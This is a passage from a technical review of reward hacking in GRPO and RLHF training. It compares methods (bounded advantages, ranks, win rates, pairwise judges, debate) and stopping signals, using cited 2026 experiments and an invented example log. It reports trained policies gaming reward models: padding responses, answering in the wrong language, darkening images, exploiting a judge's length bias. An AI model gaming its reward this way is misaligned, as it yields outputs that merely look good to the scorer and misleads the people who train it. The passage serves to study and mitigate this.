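No published experiment has tested the centered sigmoid this way. Wang and colleagues compared raw scores and the log-sigmoid at several penalties, and adding the centered sigmoid would take only one more set of runs. The two transforms have nearly the same shape well above their references, so a similar advantage at equal KL seems plausible, but the equal peaks in Fu and colleagues' experiment are a reason to doubt that it would be large.

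### Bounding the advantage instead

GRPO's division undoes much of what a bounded reward achieves, so a developer could apply the bound after that step. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this and also scores every response twice. The first score is the one that the policy could exploit. The second, called the anchor, comes from another view of the same response. The algorithm gives each response a weight w between 0 and 1, which falls as the first score rises above the anchor.

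In one of their experiments, scores ran roughly from 0 to 1 and the weight was

w = exp(−2 × max(0, gap/0.1 − 1.645)),

where the gap is the first score minus the anchor. A gap of 0.1 leaves the weight at 1. A gap of 0.2 reduces it to 0.49, and a gap of 0.3 to 0.07.

The algorithm uses these weights to compute the group's center, so a suspicious response has little effect on it. It then passes each response's distance from the center through an S-shaped function and multiplies the result by the response's weight w, which keeps the advantage between −w and w. All groups in a batch share one scale, so a group with tiny score differences no longer receives a full-strength update.

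The weights have to be applied before the center is computed. Suppose seven of eight responses score 0 and one exploits the reward model for a high score. Standard GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38. Reducing the exploiting response's advantage afterwards would not change that, so the policy would still learn to avoid seven ordinary responses. With a weight of 0.01 on the exploiting response, Tian and colleagues' method gives it an advantage of at most 0.01 and the others advantages no larger than about 0.0014 in size.

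Their first experiment provides little evidence about bounding, despite its dramatic results. It passed token IDs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so the reward model scored different text from what a person would see. Under GRPO, the policy's score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 for a reference answer, and its responses reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235. The new method avoided this and raised the *canonical* score, which the reward model gives to the properly converted text, from 3.1 to 4.9.

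But in this experiment the new method trained on the canonical score, while ordinary GRPO trained on the faulty one, so exploiting the fault earned the new method's policy no reward. The other parts of the method were hardly active. The average weight stayed above 0.98, and the bound on the reward, 10 × tanh(score/10), still had 79% of its full slope at a score of 4.9. The better reward probably explains most of the difference. Tian and colleagues also ran a control on the canonical score alone, which is the right comparison for judging what the weights and bounds add.

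The second experiment is more useful because both methods trained on the same proxy. Qwen3-4B learned to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a list of criteria. A Gemini model supplied the anchor by scoring answers without the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the results.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
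| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between them | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria credited by the proxy but not by the judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The new method achieved higher judged quality than GRPO with a lower proxy score. Stopping a GRPO run early could also lower the proxy score, but it would raise quality only if GRPO had already passed its peak quality. The result is therefore better evidence of reduced exploitation than a flat reward curve would be, although it compares the policies at the same checkpoint rather than at the same KL divergence.

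The bound is one of several changes behind that result. The method also used the anchor's scores, pooled the scale across groups and skipped groups in which too few responses seemed reliable, which at times was about 11% of groups. A run with the same bound and all the weights set to 1 would show how much the bound contributes by itself. The anchor seems likely to matter more, because it adds information that the proxy lacks, and no transform of the proxy score can do that. However, the anchor doesn't protect against errors that the two scores share. Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both scores equally, no test based on the difference between them can do better than guessing.

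## Do ranks and within-group win rates reduce exploitation?

Ranks and within-group win rates have beaten ordinary GRPO in several experiments, but most of those experiments also changed the reward model. When researchers kept the same image reward model and only converted its scores, the images drifted less toward a style the model overrated, but the benchmark gains were small. In language models, ranks raised the proxy score faster, but responses with the same proxy score were about equally good with or without ranks. In the longest runs, quality declined even though the reward was relative.

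### Win rates for image generators

Exploitation is easy to see in image generators. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) lists the usual signs late in training: the reward keeps rising while the images develop artifacts, oversaturated colours and a monotonous style.

When Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, using HPSv2 as the reward oversaturated the images and using UnifiedReward darkened them, as described earlier. Adding a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it.

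Their own method, Pref-GRPO, takes its win rates from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares all 28 pairs in each group of eight images. They evaluated the results on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image shows the requested details. The last three columns of the table come from scorers that weren't used to train any of the runs.

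| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward scores, about 12 to 13 points, were on prompts that ask for written text or logical reasoning.

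However, these measures are poor at detecting exploitation. Training on HPSv2 oversaturated the images but still raised all three outside scores, and training on UnifiedReward darkened the images but raised every score in the table. Pref-GRPO's small gains on the outside scores are therefore weak evidence about whether it reduced exploitation.

UniGenBench scores did fall under HPSv2, but the benchmark mainly checks content, and a dark image can still contain everything the prompt asked for. Wang, Li and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with those of five human annotators on 400 items, and Gemini matched the majority 83% of the time. This supports the content checks but doesn't show that they would catch a drift in brightness. The evidence of exploitation under UnifiedReward comes from the images.

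### The same scores as win rates

Pref-GRPO changed both the form of the reward and the model that supplied it, so a better reward model could explain its advantage. Wang, Li and colleagues also did a run that converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. This run separates the effects of the two changes because it kept the same reward model and discarded only the size of the gaps between its scores.

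The conversion raised the UniGenBench score by 0.70 points, or 12% of Pref-GRPO's 5.84-point advantage over UnifiedReward scores. It accounted for 17% to 26% of the advantage on the three outside scorers and on GenEval, a test of whether images show the right objects, colours and positions. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from the new judge.

Even the 0.70 points may be partly noise. The paper reports no repeated training runs for this comparison, and its tables list the untrained generator's UniGenBench score as both 61.30 and 60.97.

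The paper's example images are more encouraging, because converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the darkening. The average UnifiedReward score also ended higher than with direct training on the scores. A policy that had only moved more slowly would probably have ended with a lower score. The higher score with less darkening suggests that the policy raised the score in other ways, as it would if exploitation had fallen.

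But the paper shows the darkening only in example images. Average brightness is easy to compute, and plotting it against the raw UnifiedReward score over several runs would show whether the effect is real.

Another experiment tested how well Pref-GRPO tolerates errors by reversing each pairwise verdict with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. This is limited evidence that Pref-GRPO resists exploitation, because the reversals were random. They change an image's expected win rate from w to 0.1 + 0.8w, which preserves the expected order of the images, and normalization restores the spread. Exploitation depends on consistent errors, so a harder test would reverse verdicts only when doing so favours the darker image.

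### Rank-trained language models

Choi and colleagues compared rank advantages with ordinary GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight responses. GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won on more criteria won the comparison.

The first two results columns below summarize the rank-trained policy's win rate against the GRPO policy after the same number of training steps, over all reported checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. The last column compares the final GRPO policy with an earlier rank-trained checkpoint that had reached GRPO's best proxy score on validation prompts.

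| Model and task | Average at equal steps | Range | At equal proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, summarization | 57% | 52–61% | 52% |
| 8B, chat | 53% | 46–59% | 53% |
| 4B, summarization | 53% | 46–60% | 50% |
| 4B, chat | 53% | 47–60% | 52% |
| 1.7B, summarization | 55% | 51–62% | 52% |
| 1.7B, chat | 51% | 47–57% | – |

The rank-trained policies also had higher raw proxy scores throughout training, on both training and validation prompts. They reached GRPO's best validation score in about half as many steps.

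This is good evidence that ranks speed up training. The last column is the better test of exploitation, and the methods were nearly tied there. If two policies have gained the same proxy score and write equally good responses, the same share of each gain reflects real improvement. The small remaining leads could be noise, since reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons.

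KL divergence also rose faster with ranks, as would be expected from the larger gradients. Choi and colleagues treat KL as a limited allowance for drift, and they used the rank-trained policy's KL to decide how long to train the larger models. But they compared the policies at equal steps, when the GRPO policy had used less of its allowance.

A policy whose KL grows faster can win such comparisons without being on a better quality-KL curve. Suppose GRPO and the rank-trained policy both follow the earlier example curve with b = 0.4. When GRPO has reached 9 nats and the rank-trained policy 16, GRPO's quality is 1.68 and the rank-trained policy's is 1.78, so training on ranks appears better. If they later reach 20 and 40 nats, GRPO's quality is 1.79 and the rank-trained policy's is 1.66, so training on ranks appears worse.

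One of the six comparisons looks a little like this. On summarization with the 4B model, the rank-trained policy's average win rate fell from 57% over the first three checkpoints to 50% over the last three. But on chat with the same model, it rose from 51% to 54%, so there is no consistent pattern.

Comparing the methods at equal KL would need no new training if the checkpoints still exist. GPT-5 could judge pairs of checkpoints with the same KL from the starting policy, and compare each checkpoint with the starting policy to show whether either method eventually gets worse. If ranks still won at equal KL, they would be improving the direction in which training moves the policy. If their lead disappeared, a developer might get the same benefit from ordinary GRPO with a higher learning rate or more steps.

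The best sign that ranks do more than speed up training comes from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as avoiding commas. With the 1.7B model, the best rank-trained checkpoints scored higher than the best GRPO checkpoints and came earlier in training. A persuasive style cannot raise the score. But IFEval checks only simple constraints, and the slower GRPO run may not have reached its peak.

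### What ranking cannot correct

If the reward model prefers a flaw, the flawed response still ranks first. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six answers to a question. The reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer, so ranking by score gives that answer the maximum advantage of +2. The paper's method ranks correct answers above wrong ones and uses the reward model only to order the answers within the correct set and within the wrong set. The same wrong answer then gets an advantage of −0.4.

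They tested this on judging the risk of bias in medical trials. Average accuracy was 54.7% with ranks alone, 57.7% with GRPO and 59.5% with their method. GRPO had a correctness check in this comparison, while the rank-trained policy had only the learned reward model, so the first two figures don't show that ranks are worse than normalized scores. A better interpretation is that a correctness check adds information that the reward model lacks.

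Ranking also gives little protection against a small, consistent error. Suppose half the responses in a large group share a flaw that raises their scores by half a standard deviation, and the scores otherwise follow a normal distribution. A flawed response then outscores a sound one 64% of the time. The average advantage is higher for flawed responses than for sound ones by 0.49 under normalized GRPO, 0.48 under standardized win rates, and 0.55 under ranks from −2 to 2, so all three push the policy toward the flaw about equally hard.

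Ranks help more when the reward model's errors are large and rare. If one response in a group of eight gets a score that is far too high, normalized GRPO can push the policy away from even the best ordinary response. Ranks give the overrated response an advantage of 2 and the next best 1.43, so the policy still moves toward the next best response. Standardized win rates give them 1.53 and 1.09. Under both methods, the overrated response still gets the largest advantage.

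The other argument for ranks, from Choi and colleagues, is that reward models learn the order of responses more reliably than the gaps between them. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) argues similarly that reward-model scores have high variance and an unstable range. It uses ranks as the main reward when no reliable answer key exists, and as a supplement to rule-based checks when one does.

This argument is strongest when the reward model puts responses in the right order but the gaps between their scores are misleading. In exploitation, though, the reward model has often learned the wrong order because the preferred responses in its training data tended to share some irrelevant feature.

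### A relative reward with several dimensions

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single score with a preference model that compares responses on three learned dimensions. On each dimension, a response has two coordinates. If response A has coordinates (a₁, a₂) and response B has (b₁, b₂), A's margin over B is

a₂b₁ − a₁b₂.

Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their margin, so the margins within a group always average zero. Unlike an ordinary score, this model can represent circular preferences like those of the contradictory judge described earlier. The method averages each response's margins over the rest of its group, standardizes each dimension separately and adds the results. This is meant to stop the policy from gaining by improving one dimension while neglecting the others.

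The new policy, trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. GRPO reached 41.9% with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, trained on the same preferences. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the comparisons but supplied none of the training reward. The new policy's responses were 15% shorter, so padding probably doesn't explain its lead.

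Within-group comparison alone explains little of this gain. With only one dimension, the win rate was 44.2%, 2.3 points above GRPO's. Elsewhere, the paper gives GRPO's win rate as 43.2%, which would reduce the difference to 1 point. Normalizing each dimension separately mattered more. Putting all three dimensions on one shared scale lowered the win rate from 56.5% to 52.3% and made responses over 30% longer.

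Umer and colleagues also trained for five epochs, with and without a controller, to see whether quality would decline. The controller monitors how much of the variation between responses comes from each dimension. When one dimension's share grows too much, the controller reduces that dimension's weight and raises the KL penalty. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for preference models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

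| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2B | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8B | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8B | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Without the controller, the win rate fell 9.4 points from its peak with the smaller preference model and 8.1 points with the larger one. The reward was relative throughout, so comparing responses within a group did not prevent overoptimization.

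With the controller, the win rate stayed within a point of its peak. The controller can raise the KL penalty as much as twentyfold while it reweights the dimensions, so it is unclear which change was responsible. A run that changed only the penalty would separate the two effects. The timing is also puzzling, because the controller acts only when its drift measure exceeds 0.2. The uncontrolled runs ended the third epoch at 0.18 and 0.11, but the controlled runs were already almost 4 points ahead by then. Either drift had briefly exceeded 0.2 earlier, or some of that lead was variation between runs.

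Umer and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing each dimension will "faithfully amplify whatever biases" the preference model has learned.

### Judges that compare responses directly

A judge that sees several responses together can notice differences that separate scores miss. Ranking existing scores cannot provide this advantage. *GRRM* tested such a judge in machine translation. The table gives quality scores from a separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, for translations from English into seven languages.

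| Training reward | Judged quality |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 65.7 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 64.9 |
| Language model scoring each translation separately | 8.2 |
| BLEURT | 82.0 |
| Language model scoring the whole group together | 83.9 |

With the Bradley-Terry model and the separate language-model scores, the policy often wrote English when the prompt asked for another language. Judging the whole group together prevented this. BLEURT did almost as well, even though it also scores translations one at a time. It compares each translation with a human one, so an answer in the wrong language should score badly. Scoring responses separately therefore need not cause the two failures, which seem to come from those reward models not penalizing the wrong language.

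*GRRM* also notes a weakness of relative judgments: the best translation in a uniformly bad group can still receive a high score.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports four GRPO runs with a reward model that scores one response at a time. Exploitation occurred in two runs, which the paper attributes to scoring responses separately. One policy answered every input with exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. But training settings also mattered, because the other two runs avoided exploitation with the same kind of reward. One trained fewer parameters, and the other had a lower learning rate and a KL penalty 25 times as strong as in the failed runs.

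The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that pairwise verdicts worked better than separate scores, which used only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. The judge compared each response with a fixed anchor response. It still favored longer responses, so the reward included a length penalty.

A contest with a fixed total reward doesn't by itself stop a policy from exploiting the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Apart from penalties, the solver's and the critic's rewards added to 1. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. With a word limit, the solver's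 accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. When the judge saw only the solutions, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising.

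## Can a reward plateau tell you when to stop training?

Fu and colleagues propose stopping training when the reward curve flattens, which could let a developer run fewer outside evaluations. They report that with the centered sigmoid, the curve levels off during a long stretch of training in which the judged win rate stays high. The rule fits their PPO runs but not all of their GRPO runs, and a within-group win rate gives no plateau to wait for.

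### Which curve levels off?

Fu and colleagues describe a plateau in the "training reward", which would normally mean the sigmoid output. Their charts instead plot the raw proxy score on held-out prompts, which can keep rising after the sigmoid output has saturated. The raw score levels off only when the policy stops finding responses that the reward model scores higher. In PPO, the sigmoid can cause this by giving the KL penalty more weight as the lead grows. A developer copying the rule should apply it to the raw score.

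The case for the rule is that the sigmoid policy kept a high win rate throughout the two-epoch PPO run, so stopping a few tenths of an epoch late would have done little harm. Stopping late would have done much more harm in the runs on raw scores, where the reward curve turned only after exploitation was well under way. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B with PPO on raw scores, exploitation began around step 1,500, but the proxy score didn't collapse until about step 2,600. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the win rate fell while the score climbed from about 4.5 to 5.5 over 2,000 steps, before the score collapsed.

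But a long stable stretch also weakens the evidence that the plateau tells you when to stop. If quality is high throughout, any step in the stretch is a good place to stop, including one chosen in advance. Showing that the plateau adds information would require comparing it with a fixed step count across runs that peak at different times. Fu and colleagues don't report such a comparison, or say how flat the curve must be, and for how long, to count as a plateau. Relying on the plateau instead of judging checkpoints also avoids little work when a language model is the judge, since ten checkpoints with 256 prompts each, judged in both orders, come to 5,120 comparisons per run.

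### Runs where the rule fails

Stopping at a reward plateau works only if the raw score stops rising before quality falls. In the GRPO run on Llama3.1-8B, the raw score was still rising with the sigmoid reward while the win rate fell, so a developer waiting for a plateau would have kept training.

The average win rate within a group is constant, apart from ties, so a rule that stops training at a plateau would end the run immediately. Applying the rule to the raw score avoids that problem, but the raw score is less likely to level off, because the training signal from win rates and ranks doesn't weaken as scores rise.

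A plateau can also have causes unrelated to quality. The learning rate may have decayed, or most groups may contain tied rewards, so that few prompts still produce an update.

### KL divergence, length and second opinions

A jump in KL divergence shows that the policy has moved quickly, but a low KL is only weak evidence that training is going well. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model during GRPO training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and KL never exceeded 0.01. With so few questions, that fall is only just larger than chance would explain, but by the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 points.

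The KL may look tiny partly because of its units. GRPO code usually logs KL per token, and 0.007 nats per token over a 300-token response adds up to about 2 nats, the same KL from the original policy that best-of-19 sampling produces.

Response length is easy to log, and exploitation can make responses longer or shorter. Padding is more familiar, but in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), GRPO first raised the reward and then drove the model toward very short, cut-off answers. Setting a minimum length stabilized the run. A length alarm therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit, and it will still miss any exploit that leaves length unchanged. Developers can add alarms for other known habits, but a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likens this to whack-a-mole.

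If a second reward model's score falls while the proxy score rises, that is a strong warning, but a steady score is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In *GRPO-Guard*, the baseline image generators showed clear exploitation without a significant drop in PickScore, one of the outside scorers.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead train the reward model to compress each response into an internal representation that keeps what predicts human preference and discards the rest. They then fit a normal distribution to the representations of the starting policy's responses, and flag later responses that would be, for example, one-in-a-hundred outliers under that distribution. A rising share of outliers suggests exploitation and can be used as a signal to stop training. The method requires a specially trained reward model, and it can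 flag unusual responses that aren't bad.

### New prompts, same reward model

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model. The last of eight stages used GRPO with an open reward model from the Skywork series. The reward was the reward model's raw score, minus a penalty if the response was too long and its score was positive. The team logged the training reward, the response length and, every five steps, the reward on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

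The Arena-Hard curve can show whether gains in score carry over to prompts outside the training set, but not whether the responses are better, because the same Skywork model scores the responses to both sets of prompts.

The win rates on Arena-Hard are better evidence, since Claude Sonnet 4 judged them. They rose during the stage from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, so the stage evidently helped. But Chang and colleagues report these win rates only for the start of the stage and the released checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether iteration 29 came before or after the peak. Tests of other abilities were also useful, because in a trial with prompts from HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse while the reward rose slowly.

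### Do training and held-out rewards rise together?

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, turn the comparison between training and held-out rewards into a measurement. They fit a smooth curve to each reward R, with a starting value R₀ and a plateau R∞, and convert the reward to a measure of progress:

u = (R − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀).

A plot of held-out progress against training progress follows the diagonal if the two keep pace and falls below it if held-out progress lags. A second measure is the rate at which the held-out reward approaches its plateau, divided by the same rate for the training reward. A ratio near 1 suggests healthy training, while a ratio near 0 suggests exploitation.

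They tested this on three models learning grade-school mathematics, with groups of 4 and 16 responses. With groups of 4, held-out progress lagged in two of the models. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because the reward came from checking the final answer, and ordinary overfitting to the training questions would look the same. The held-out curves in those runs also had few points, and the fitted curves explained only 55% to 69% of their variation.

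The ratio is least reliable near a plateau, where a developer would want to use it. As the training reward levels off, its rate of change approaches zero, and dividing by it produces spikes that Ghosh and colleagues dismiss as numerical artifacts. The plateau values also come from fits to finished runs, which a developer doesn't have during training. Because the method scales each curve to its own plateau, a run whose held-out accuracy levels off at 40% can look as healthy as one that reaches 90%.

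Their logs of the spread within groups are more practical. When the reward is flat and the scores within many groups are tied, the training signal may have run out. For one of the models, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a substantial share of groups eventually had tied scores. A developer who transforms the reward should log the spread of the raw scores, because the transform changes the spread.

Ghosh and colleagues also recommend reading KL alongside entropy, which measures how varied the policy's next-token choices are. Rising KL with falling entropy means that the policy is concentrating on fewer responses, but it doesn't show whether those responses are good.

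### Can a language model spot exploitation during training?

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give a language model, GLM 5.2, 32 of the policy's responses with their raw scores every five training steps. GLM 5.2 looks for bad habits in the responses that the reward model scores highly, and any habit it finds in at least two groups goes on a list. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and each match lowers the response's score by 0.5 points.

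They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, with and without the penalties.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Story writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the raw score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, so a developer waiting for a plateau would have trained past the benchmark peak. GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured the penalized policy, but scores from two other judges showed the same pattern on counselling.

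The method detects exploitation during training, but only after a habit has begun to spread. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the method, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered the habit. The small sample explains part of the delay. If each response independently has a 2% chance of showing a habit, a sample of two responses from each of 16 groups has only a 13% chance of showing it in at least two groups. If the habit appears in 10% of responses, that chance is 84%.

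A new penalty alone is not a reason to stop training. In the counselling run, the first penalty appeared at step 5 and new ones were still appearing at step 187. Some cover habits that are harmless in a single reply, such as overusing dashes. The list of penalties is more useful to the developer as a guide to what to look for in the responses.

A list of habits found with one reward model may not help with a new one. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits they had found. The policy still exploited the retrained model, and the new penalties were mostly different from the old ones.

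### A small, regular sample of judgments

Judging a sample of responses at each checkpoint measures quality more directly than any of the signals that are easier to collect. Even a modest sample can reveal a large decline. In the science experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A flat gold score is less conclusive, because Wang, Du and colleagues found that exploitation can grow while the score stays the same.

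*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training after two consecutive drops in an outside evaluation. In a simulation of a shared computing cluster, this rule caught 99% of exploiting runs and stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in training loss caught only 38% of exploiting runs and stopped 25% of healthy ones. However, the simulation assumed that the loss flattens at similar points in both kinds of run, so the loss rule was unlikely to distinguish them.

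The two-drop rule is also sensitive to evaluation noise. If true quality stayed constant over ten checkpoints and each measurement had independent noise, the rule would stop training 77% of the time. This does little harm when a run has stopped improving, but the same noise could also end a run that is improving slowly. A safer rule requires the total drop to exceed the margin of error.

### A worked log

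Suppose a developer trains a policy on the centered sigmoid reward, using GRPO without standard-deviation normalization. At each checkpoint, a judge not used in training makes 400 comparisons between the current policy and the starting policy. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Sigmoid reward | Raw lead | KL (nats) | Length (tokens) | Raw spread within groups | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
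| 400 | 0.95 | 4.2 | 12 | 230 | 1.3 | 62% |
| 600 | 0.95 | 4.8 | 17 | 240 | 1.3 | 66% |
| 800 | 0.95 | 5.3 | 23 | 260 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 5.9 | 30 | 280 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 1,200 | 0.95 | 6.6 | 39 | 350 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 1,400 | 0.95 | 7.4 | 50 | 440 | 0.7 | 60% |

The sigmoid reward stays at 0.95 because a growing minority of poor responses offsets the higher leads on the others. A developer who stopped at step 600 because this column was flat would have missed 5 points of improvement. The raw lead never levels off, so a developer who waited for it to plateau would have trained past the peak.

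At step 1,200, the win rate is 5 points below its highest value, but the margin of error on that difference is 6.4 points. Responses are also 25% longer than at the previous checkpoint, and their scores within each group are more alike. These changes don't prove that quality fell, but together they justify pausing the run, reading some responses and raising the number of comparisons to 1,400 at each of steps 1,000 and 1,200, which would cut the margin to 3.4 points. If the gap stayed near 5 points, the developer should stop training and keep the checkpoint from step 1,000.

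A developer who kept training without pausing would see the win rate drop 11 points by step 1,400, which is enough to justify stopping without more comparisons. If the win rate had instead stayed at 71% from step 1,000 to step 1,400, the developer would still have a good case for stopping, because the policy would have drifted another 20 nats with no measured improvement.
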